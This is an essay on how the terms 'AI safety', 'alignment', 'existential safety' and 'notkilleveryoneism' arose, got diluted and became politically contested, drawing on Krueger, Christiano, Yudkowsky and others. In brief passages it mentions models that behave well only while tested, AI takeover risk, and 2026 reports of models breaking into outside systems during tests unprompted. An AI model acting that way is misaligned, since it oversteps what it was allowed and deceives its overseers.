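Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote about "value alignment", which roughly means matching a machine's goals to humanity's values. In a 2014 paper, MIRI used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky was using "AI alignment" by 2016. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had been blogging about "AI control". He recalls in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* that he switched to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and MIRI.

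Yudkowsky thought "safety" made the subject sound like an optional extra. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge.

For a few years, "alignment" worked well as a label. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, that the term was more specific than "AI safety" and had become more popular for technical work on existential risk. The LessWrong user who asked *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* had noticed the preference only among people in the same community who worked on existential risk, and who could therefore use the word to find each other.

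Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that this changed with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. If a user listed English words with their French translations and stopped after "apple", GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". But it didn't follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text. Developers used alignment techniques to turn this kind of model into a product anyone could use, and alignment, which most AI researchers had dismissed, became commercially important.

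Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that the word originally meant getting a model to *want* to do what people want. A model that has never encountered the French word for "apple" will fail to translate it, even if it wants to. In the looser sense, fixing that failure is alignment work, and so is tuning an image generator to avoid output that would embarrass the company that made it.

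*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem". They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI's reasoning intelligible, solving problems as the user specified them, and ensuring that AI has good long-term effects on society. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

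### Was "alignment" ever narrow?

Krueger once proposed that researchers use "alignment" only for getting an AI to try to do what people intend, and "existential safety" for the larger aim of preventing extinction. He illustrated the difference by imagining that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. The world might end by noon, even though everyone would be using their new intelligence exactly as they intended.

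The proposal started an argument about what "alignment" had originally meant. One participant said the term was broad from the beginning, citing an early definition by Yudkowsky that covered the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". The participant blamed most of the confusion on Christiano, who later defined alignment as building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

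Christiano at first doubted that this definition was as old as the participant believed, but then accepted that it was. He still thought most people had used the word more narrowly. The problems Yudkowsky discussed in a 2016 talk, for instance, were all about giving machines the right goals. Christiano also called the broad definition "extremely bad", because it includes any work that makes AI turn out well. Research on fairness or on making AI more capable would count if it helped. People who define the word this way, he added, can't complain when its meaning drifts.

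Elsewhere Christiano wrote that there was "no time when alignment meant 'AI doesn't kill everyone'". The person he was answering conceded that the word had never referred only to existential risk, but said that discussions on LessWrong had mostly been about that risk. When Bostrom wrote about controlling a superintelligence, he did not have gender bias in mind.

Christiano seems to be right about the definitions, since none of the early ones was limited to extinction. But a term can become diluted even if it was never narrowly defined. In 2016, a search for "AI alignment" would mostly have turned up work on very advanced AI, because hardly anyone working on other topics used the phrase. The same search now also turns up a great deal of work on making chatbots follow instructions.

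The narrower meaning also does not cover every catastrophe. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under this definition, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen is aligned with the novice.

Krueger worries that the confusion makes AI seem safer than it is. A company may call a model "aligned" when it has only seen the model behave well, which doesn't prove the model is trustworthy. Researchers may also assume that methods for today's chatbots will work on a superintelligence, or that an aligned AI can't cause a disaster.

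Several people have tried to fix the vocabulary. After the argument over his definition, Christiano began to say "intent alignment". *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "aimability" for making an AI pursue whatever goal its makers choose, and "goalcraft" for choosing a good goal. OpenAI named its team for controlling much smarter machines "Superalignment", which suggests that "alignment" alone no longer meant that. LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page lists a 2026 post titled "Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment". One of Krueger's readers prefers "friendliness", the Singularity Institute's old word, arguing that an ant doesn't care whether a vastly superior being shares its goals as long as the being is friendly to ants.

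### "AI existential safety"

Krueger says people popularised "AI existential safety" specifically to counter the dilution of "AI safety". He used the short form, "x-safety", in his 2021 thesis, though the term may well be older. AI existential safety means preventing existential risk from AI by any method, including laws and international agreements. Burden and colleagues adopted the term for their academic history of the field, and Christiano considers it a reasonable name for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

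"AI existential safety" clearly excludes the bank's loans, the teenager's depression and the embarrassing pictures. It includes the pathogen and the escape only if they pose an existential risk. The term is less exact than it sounds, however, because an "existential" catastrophe may leave humanity in existence with its prospects badly reduced, as one participant pointed out in the discussion of Krueger's proposal. Another complained that people easily shorten the term to "AI safety", which brings back the original problem.

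It is also hard to say which research belongs under the name. A method for reading a model's internal workings might help prevent extinction, or only help a company sell a better chatbot. Krueger therefore uses "existential safety" for the problem and the community that worries about it, and thinks researchers should name their technical work separately.

The term "existential safety" has kept its meaning, but mainly among specialists. Krueger, writing in about 2026, thinks "AI safety" has "come full circle" and that people often use it as shorthand for existential safety again, although it still covers other concerns. If he is right, the longer term is less necessary.

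### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The idea predates the word. In June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that, with existing techniques, "please don't disassemble literally everyone" was too much to ask of a powerful AI. He said he would settle for one with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Other writers credit Yudkowsky with coining "AI notkilleveryoneism", but no dated first use by him is known. The earliest known uses are from early 2023. In February Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #1* had a section of "bad AI safety dontkilleveryoneism takes", and by *AI #3*, in early March, he was writing "NotKillEveryoneism". On 21 March MIRI (2023) published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The varied spelling suggests that the word was still new, and MIRI probably added "alignment" in brackets because some readers wouldn't know it.

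Yudkowsky's reasons are also known mostly from other people's accounts. A LessWrong commenter quoted him as saying that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Another commenter replied that people usually call those topics AI ethics. The critic who wrote about "doomers" says Yudkowsky wanted a name that outsiders could not take over the way they had taken over "safety" and then "alignment". This fits Yudkowsky's later complaint to Albergotti that preventing extinction and making loans fair needed different names.

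"Notkilleveryoneism" is hard to broaden because it is so blunt. Safety is a matter of degree, so a bank can plausibly describe a fairer lending model as "safer", but not as progress in notkilleveryoneism, because unfair loans don't threaten to kill everyone. A company that used the word to advertise a content filter would also remind its customers of human extinction. One LessWrong commenter added that practically everyone in history would agree on whether an AI had killed everyone, whereas ideas about what counts as an offensive remark differ and change quickly.

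In the same discussion, someone argued that the two problems were connected. If engineers can't stop a chatbot from swearing when a user wants it to, they probably can't stop it from destroying the planet when a user's instructions imply that it should. That is a good reason to study failures of control together, but engineers can do so and still use different words for the two problems.

Mowshowitz used the word "NotKillEveryoneism" to show which kind of danger he meant. Most of *AI #3* is about current developments such as job losses and image generators, and he put bad arguments about extinction under the heading "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes". He hoped to turn these into a numbered list so that he could cite an argument by number instead of answering it again.

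### Objections to the word

Many people find the word "notkilleveryoneism" hard to take seriously. Christiano called it an "amusing proposal", although he was sympathetic to using it for the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. In his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down*, Yudkowsky expressed the idea without the word, asking for safety "in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'". The word's joking tone can be a handicap with outsiders, especially for people trying to show that their fears are not science fiction, and a government is unlikely to use it in the name of an institute.

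The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the word "notkilleveryoneism" sounds like common sense but conceals an unusual philosophy. "And who on earth would want to be a not-notkilleveryoneist?" he asked. He argued that everyone alive today will die eventually, with or without AI, and suspected that people who used the word cared mainly about who or what would control the distant future. *Response to nostalgebraist* answers that people can have two reasons for wanting to prevent the same disaster: they may dislike the future the AI would build, and they may also not want it to murder them and their children. It adds that an ordinary person has every right to care only about the murder, so it is fair to mention that first.

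The post led to an exchange on LessWrong about whether the word is accurate. One commenter thought that if AI took over, it would more likely than not leave some people alive, because it might care about them slightly or gain something by sparing them. The commenter still thought there was a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die, but considered it misleading to name the whole problem after an outcome that was not the most likely one. The commenter said that someone who opposed Vladimir Putin because his power might lead to a catastrophic war would not call this work "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism".

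Taken literally, "notkilleveryoneism" doesn't cover a pathogen that kills half of humanity, or an AI takeover that leaves survivors, though such a takeover could still be an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%, and the chance that it kills everyone, if one happens, at 40%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the chance of a takeover that leaves survivors is 24%.

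The post's writer accepted much of this. He replied that he didn't use the word himself, and agreed that he should consider whether he thought extinction was much less likely than takeover. He also changed a sentence about doomers being unhappy about "AI killing all humans" to refer only to the possibility. Yudkowsky doesn't treat "everyone" as certain, and has sometimes mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

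"Notkilleveryoneism" describes an aim, and people can share it without expecting everyone to die, just as they can support fire prevention without expecting their house to burn down. But a listener will probably assume that the speaker does expect everyone to die, so the commenter's advice to be careful with the word seems right.

Another problem is that the word refers to an outcome and doesn't describe what its researchers do. A student who enrols in a course on interpretability or robustness knows roughly what to expect. Christiano uses terms like these for technical problems, and usually describes the larger goal in a longer phrase, such as "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us".

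Most of the people "notkilleveryoneism" was meant to describe never adopted it. They still have no agreed name, and many outsiders call them "doomers", which some of them find insulting. One LessWrong commenter complained of having to choose between "AI safety" and "doomers" when people called the first inaccurate and the second rude, and chose "doomers". Someone else suggested "AI pessimists", but that would also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI who are scathing about fears of extinction.

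### Does every successful term become diluted?

In the discussion of Krueger's proposal, one participant predicted that any term for catastrophic risk would either fail to become mainstream or be somewhat diluted for a time. The only lasting remedy, in this view, was to make the idea of catastrophic risk itself mainstream. Someone also warned that "catastrophic risk" could come to cover the deaths of dozens of people instead of millions or billions. "Existential risk" seemed safer, though not perfectly safe.

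In the table, the mild cases are the bank's loans, the teenager's depression and the embarrassing pictures.

| Term | Does it exclude the mild cases? | Can an official use it? | Has it kept its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety | Only while "AGI" has a strict meaning and AGI is not yet a product | Yes | Partly |
| AI alignment | No | Yes | No |
| AI existential safety | Yes | Yes, with an explanation | Yes, among specialists |
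| AI notkilleveryoneism | Yes | No | Yes, among the few who use it |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The warning about "catastrophic risk" came close to describing California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. For anyone who needs the term to mean millions of deaths, that threshold dilutes it. But the law also excludes mild cases by limiting the kinds of incident that count. And John Fox's work on medical software showed that "catastrophic" had never been reserved for the largest disasters.

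"Superintelligence" is a clearer case. Philosophers and AI researchers used it in a fairly strict sense, but in September 2026 the American government made it the official word for all AI.

The prediction is hard to disprove because a term that keeps its meaning but stays obscure also fits it. "AI existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism" are therefore weak evidence for it. The words "for a time" also matter, because if Krueger is right that "AI safety" has come full circle, a diluted term can at least partly recover its original meaning. In that case, the participant's remedy may have worked better than any of the new names.

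"Human extinction" may be the best counterexample, since it is widely understood and still means the death of every human being. OpenAI used the term in 2023 to explain why it was setting up the Superalignment team. Anderson Cooper needed no special vocabulary when he asked Amodei on television in 2026 whether AI could kill all humans. But "extinction" doesn't cover a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. It is also an awkward title for a research department because it names a disaster.

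## Should the term cover all harms or only catastrophic ones?

None of the new names has replaced "AI safety", so people still argue about what that term should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* makes the most systematic case for a broad definition. In it, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have, an approach called conceptual engineering. They care about the label because a field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

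### Three definitions and two purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions, which they call conceptions.

| Conception | A project belongs to AI safety if | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Using AI to create new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic | It aims to prevent catastrophes from future AI | Making a bank's present model fair |
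| Engineering | It applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers would describe this as a gap between the manifest concept and the operative one. If a nightclub's owner believes the door policy is "anyone over 18", but the doormen also turn away people in trainers, the owner's rule is the manifest concept and the doormen's rule is the operative one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people in AI safety to apply the Safety Conception in practice too.

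The Safety Conception is broad, but it doesn't cover every moral question about AI. If researchers study why the bank's model refuses good applicants in order to correct it, their work is AI safety. If they design a way to explain rejections to applicants simply because applicants deserve an explanation, their work falls outside the term, because its aim is respect or justice rather than reducing harm.

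Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what the research everyone already calls AI safety has in common, and whether it helps reduce the harm that AI causes.

On the first purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception draws an arbitrary line. Much of the field's central work, such as interpretability and training on human feedback, uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception leaves out work such as Bostrom's, which is clearly relevant to AI safety but doesn't use an engineer's methods.

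A shared cause is a good reason for researchers to cooperate but a weaker reason to put them in one field. Smoking causes both heart disease and lung cancer, yet hospitals treat them in separate departments. Someone who prefers the Catastrophic Conception could also say that interpretability belongs to AI safety when people do it to prevent catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that two teams might then run the same experiment and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing AI safety, which they call gatekeeping. Asking about motives would make little sense for a conference, but a funder has some reason to do it, because the two teams may go on to run quite different experiments.

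For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organised around each definition. People in the first choose which projects to pursue and which experts to consult solely by how much each would reduce harm from AI. In the other two, some promising projects are automatically at a disadvantage because they address the wrong kind of harm or use the wrong methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm.

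This result depends heavily on how they state the purpose. If the aim is to reduce every harm from AI, a field that ignores some harms is already at a disadvantage. Someone whose aim is to prevent extinction could use the same argument to reach the Catastrophic Conception. The comparison also considers the AI safety community on its own. If AI ethics researchers are already working on unfair loans, loan applicants don't necessarily suffer when AI safety researchers don't work on them.

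Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority under their definition. They answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had more merit, though they suspect it doesn't.

Merit can be very hard to judge, however. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would stop a bank's model from unfairly refusing 2,000 people a year, and the funder could check the result by counting. The second would slightly lower the probability of a disaster that kills a billion people. Nobody can measure the size of that reduction, which would save 1,000 lives on average if it were one in a million but only one life if it were one in a billion.

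Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A committee that wants solid evidence of merit might therefore choose the bank project every time, even if the other project were worth more. But if the committee accepted any tiny probability of a huge disaster as sufficient reason, applicants could justify almost anything. Judging work on its merits is a fair rule, but people would still disagree about how much work on catastrophes is worth.

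Their proposals go well beyond vocabulary. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. They would object to a separate field for existential risk whatever its name, so calling it "AGI safety" wouldn't satisfy them.

Critics of a catastrophic-only definition also fear that it would let a company talk about distant disasters while resisting regulation of its present products. That could happen, but a company can also exploit a broad definition by counting its content moderators as safety staff.

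### Whom a narrow field leaves out

Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made the political case for breadth in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that when advanced technologies are left unchecked, people use them "to pursue power and profit" at the expense of rights and democracy.

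Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that November for researchers from both AI safety and AI ethics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued there that a basic mathematical result about AI safety also supports including more people (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved this result for a person who cares about several things but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Under certain assumptions, the machine will eventually make the person much worse off, because it takes from whatever the objective omits to get more of what the objective includes. The cleaning robot's designer made this mistake by leaving damage out of the robot's formula.

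Hadfield-Menell replaced the several things with several people. Suppose a city has 30 buses, ten each in the north, east and west, and a program reassigns them to carry as many passengers as possible. If the program counts passengers only in the north and the east, it will keep moving buses out of the west until none are left, so people there end up worse off than before rather than just missing an improvement.

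Some audience members doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If many northerners work in the west, the program may leave some buses there to serve them. Even if the proof does apply, the argument is mainly about whose interests a system's designers should consider. It doesn't show that people who study bus routes and people who study systems that escape should belong to one field.

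*AI Safety for Everyone* objects to treating existential risk as central to AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that this framing may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently, and that it could mislead the public into thinking safety is only about existential risk. They add that it may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

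The exclusion is worth taking seriously. At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described an AI safety community held together by its own online forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Valenzuela and Harding call this community remarkably well organised but see a risk that people so alike will exclude outsiders from the conversation.

Silva and Oduro point to several papers in their collection which found that methods for making language models less toxic, and programs for detecting hate speech, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These findings were presented as ethics, so a safety team that read only safety papers could make its filter stricter without learning which users it was silencing. This is perhaps the most practical argument for a joint field, because the safety measure itself causes the harm.

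Silva and Oduro argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. They observe that AI companies' safety frameworks, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, generally require action over weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not over racial discrimination.

This seems too strong as a general claim, since extinction would kill everyone, including Black people. It is more persuasive about harms that accumulate. Silva and Oduro cite a deployed health program that referred too few Black patients for care. Over several years, a program like that could kill more people than the 50 deaths or injuries in California's definition of a catastrophe without any single incident crossing the threshold.

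### Different problems, different names

The case for a narrow definition starts from the differences between the harms. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," Yudkowsky told Albergotti. A specialist in fair lending can run a bank's model on last year's applications, find a pattern of discrimination and correct it next month, but a specialist in loss of control has to worry that a model will behave well only while it is being tested, and may not get a chance to correct a failure.

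The premise is sound, but it doesn't require complete separation. The toxicity filters show that people working on one problem can make another worse, and they are more likely to notice if they talk to the people working on the other problem.

Albergotti argued that no agency or profession could handle every effect of AI. He imagined the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm, also having to fight discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He also thought the people who guard against an accidental nuclear war should not have to make image generators reflect ethnic diversity. He held this view without sharing Yudkowsky's fears, since he regarded the AI of 2024 as a set of automation tools.

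The comparison is a good argument for separate agencies, and the United States does have other bodies for discrimination, consumer products and pollution. It is a weaker argument about the word "safety". OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission both have the word in their names, but people don't expect either to inspect aircraft because the rest of the name shows what each agency covers. "AI safety" specifies the technology but not the kind of harm.

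One body can also deal with very different dangers if it has the right staff. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regulates risks ranging from stress at work to explosions at chemical plants, and it employs specialists for the plants.

Another argument for a narrow definition is that people overlook rare, enormous harms among common, smaller ones. Common harms produce complaints, lawsuits and statistics. Managers can watch the numbers improve and believe safety is improving in general.

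Something like this happened at the oil company BP. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were under control. Fewer workers were slipping or cutting their hands, but those rates didn't measure the risk that a tower would overflow with fuel.

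The explosion is a good warning for AI companies that report a single safety score. But BP's managers confused "personal safety" with "process safety" even though the oil industry already had separate names for them. They needed to measure the two separately and to make someone senior responsible for reviewing the process safety measurements.

In AI, the record so far only partly supports the fear that smaller harms will crowd out catastrophic ones. Governments that used "safety" broadly still kept pathogens and loss of control on their lists. When Britain narrowed its institute's work in 2025, officials dropped the smaller harms of bias and disinformation, at least on paper (Fortune, 2025).

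### Does attention to one harm take it from another?

People on both sides often assume that attention is scarce. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Supporters of a narrow definition fear that talk about bias will push out talk about extinction.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why the effect could go either way. Suppose the two fields receive 50 units of money each. If the total can't change, 20 more units for safety means 20 fewer for ethics. But publicity about extinction might make people take AI's dangers more seriously in general. If the total rose to 140 and safety took 80 of it, ethics would have 60, which is more than it started with. (The numbers are invented.)

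Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, cites two early studies. Grunewald found that various signs of attention and funding for AI ethics clearly increased over the rest of 2023 after two open letters about AI's dangers that spring. The release of GPT-4 the same spring could also explain the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

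Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran a larger test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

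The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who saw them thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not find this decrease again.

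People in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had seen. This is some evidence against Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about misleading the public, although the researchers varied the subject of the headlines, not the meaning of "AI safety".

This is good evidence that people can worry about both things, but weaker evidence that the two don't compete for money and time. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a minister with room for one bill, or a company with a fixed number of chips, has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether attention to extinction distracts from immediate harms, so their result doesn't settle whether attention to immediate harms distracts from extinction.

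Silva and Oduro's counts agree with the experiments, since ethics roughly kept its share of conference papers while safety grew. The direct evidence of a safety team lacking resources comes from OpenAI, where Leike complained that the team had lost out to "shiny products" and didn't blame people working on bias.

### Nelson's history and Yudkowsky's suspicion

Nelson denies that anyone has broadened the term. She told Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms "always included a broad definition of safety", and that Britain had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. She pointed to a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the time of the Bletchley summit. She said the American approach covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

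The Blueprint that Nelson oversaw partly supports her. It came out in 2022, a year before Bletchley, and its "Safe and Effective Systems" principle, as Tech Policy Press explains, treats discrimination and bias as harms to address. But the Blueprint also has a separate principle for discrimination, and it shows how the White House used "safe", not how researchers used "AI safety" in the years before. Albergotti reports that people working on bias and surveillance had until recently seen themselves as in entirely separate fields.

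Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Nelson about the best definition but not about the history. They write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". That isn't quite right either, since Hibbard's examples in 2003 included AIs that enrich their owners at everyone else's expense. The evidence supports Nelson if she means that engineers and regulators applied "safety" to many kinds of harm from software. There is much less evidence that "AI safety" commonly included unfair loans before about 2022.

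The answer would not decide which definition people should use now. For example, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable," and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful" of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Häggström's reading of the dispute gives this guess some support. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side.

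Critics who wanted people to stop talking about extinction did not necessarily want to take over the word "safety", and many disliked and avoided it. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, quotes Harris's promise to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Despite that breadth, Chen was uneasy that the speech had "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". By Silva and Oduro's count, academics who study racial harm hardly ever describe it as a safety problem, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to take over the word.

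The broad definitions also still included extinction. Harris's spectrum began with "threats to humanity as a whole". If Krueger is right, people worried about extinction had themselves started broadening the term years earlier to win respectability. Yudkowsky presented his view as a guess, and it may be true of some individuals, but little evidence supports it as an explanation of the whole change.

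### Allies and their opponents

A broad term can attract people who would never join a campaign against human extinction. Nelson noted that there was some support in both American parties for addressing problems such as teenagers' mental health and fraud against older people. A senator who cares about these problems may vote for an "AI safety" institute that also tests whether models can help people make pathogens.

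But the allies may agree on little beyond the term. Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract term to a box with a false bottom, because people can put in whatever ideas they like and take them out again unnoticed. One supporter of "AI safety" may be thinking of machines that escape human control and another of chatbots that produce racist text, and each may be dismayed to learn what the other wants the government to do.

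Broadening the term to win allies can also attract those allies' opponents. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for messages between staff of the American AI Safety Institute and members of its consortium that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". Lawyers looking for censorship would have had no obvious reason to investigate people who test models for weapons risks if the institute's remit had not been so broad.

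By then the new administration had turned against the word. Vance told the Paris summit that February, the successor to those at Bletchley and Seoul, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) lists four priorities from the speech, including removing ideological bias from AI. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also said this focus didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

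Within days, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was including the AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff. In July Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One example in the Federal Register text is a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The two meanings of safety conflict in this example, which presents a rule against offending people as an obstacle to saving them.

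So the panel attendee who feared in 2024 that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI" had reason to worry. But a narrow definition might not have prevented conservative opposition. Vance identified "AI safety" with the title of the earlier conference, the Bletchley summit, where Britain had deliberately kept bias off the agenda. His main complaints were about excessive caution and regulation. Axios attributed White House policy to innovation, national security and competition. A government that wants companies to build faster will probably dislike warnings about extinction at least as much as warnings about bias.

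Krueger thinks the association did matter. In *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology companies used it to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The dismissal was easier, he says, because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. He adds that later studies found the models biased against conservatives, which has made bias a concern for both parties. He isn't sure how well the tactic worked, and concludes that confusion over the term has not harmed the discussion too badly.

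Events in 2026 mostly support his view. Officials were still removing the word "safety". NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new focus on innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). But Mascellino's headline called the White House agreement with six companies a "safety" accord, and in November the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre Lutnick renamed in 2025 as a "U.S. center for AI safety".

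The Trump administration was also divided on AI oversight. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while others, including David Sacks, remained wary of anything that might slow development. Curi also writes that Americans were "increasingly anxious about AI safety". Readers evidently still understood the phrase, even if they had different dangers in mind.

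### "Responsible AI", named harms and branches

Andrew Ng, who had once compared fear of superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars, would drop the term altogether. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng (2025) welcomed Vance's speech and argued that AI is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. He compared it to a laptop, which people can use well or badly, and contrasted it with an aeroplane, which may crash even with a skilled pilot if it is badly built. He preferred "responsible AI" because it directs attention to the people who choose how to use the technology. He wanted to eliminate harmful uses such as fake pornography, but thought the Bletchley summit had wasted time on science fiction.

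Ng's emphasis on use has something in common with the engineering meaning of safety. His term suits a bank that refuses good applicants or a company whose chatbot talks to a depressed teenager, but it fits much less well when a system escapes control. In 2026 several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The testers had not asked the models to do this, so they were more like the badly built aeroplane than the misused laptop. The laptop is itself a doubtful example, because manufacturers have recalled millions of laptop batteries that could catch fire.

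Ng's letter illustrates Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's third drawback, because his dislike of one kind of safety work put him off the word. But his replacement, "responsible AI", fared no better politically, because the Trump administration objected to the concerns themselves, whatever they were called. NIST told scientists working with the AI Safety Institute to remove that phrase from their work, along with "AI safety" and "AI fairness", according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

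Aguirre advised naming the particular concern each time. This takes a few extra words but prevents much confusion. An executive who says "ten people here work on loss of control" can't easily mislead a legislator, and a critic of content rules can attack those rules without attacking tests for weapons. Legislators already do this when they define the harm a law covers. The advice is harder to follow when naming an institute, a conference or a university course that covers several concerns.

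One compromise is a single field with named branches. Medicine covers both acne and cancer, with different specialists for each. AI safety could similarly have branches for catastrophic risk, product harms and fairness, each with its own experts and budget. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes a step in this direction by proposing new areas that extend existing safety work to the social systems around AI. Gilardi made a similar point about public debate, telling the University of Zurich's news service that it "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

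Dividing the field into branches would give Yudkowsky the different names he wants and Nelson the broad field she wants, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably worry about the branches becoming the separate teams they want to abolish. To address that worry, researchers in different branches need to read each other's work, or the people who build a toxicity filter won't find out whom it harms. To avoid BP's mistake, each branch also needs its own measurements, or good results on everyday harms will hide bad ones on catastrophic risk.

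The branches would also have to agree on who may use "AI safety" without an adjective. Even if specialists always say "catastrophic" or "product," journalists will drop the adjective from headlines.
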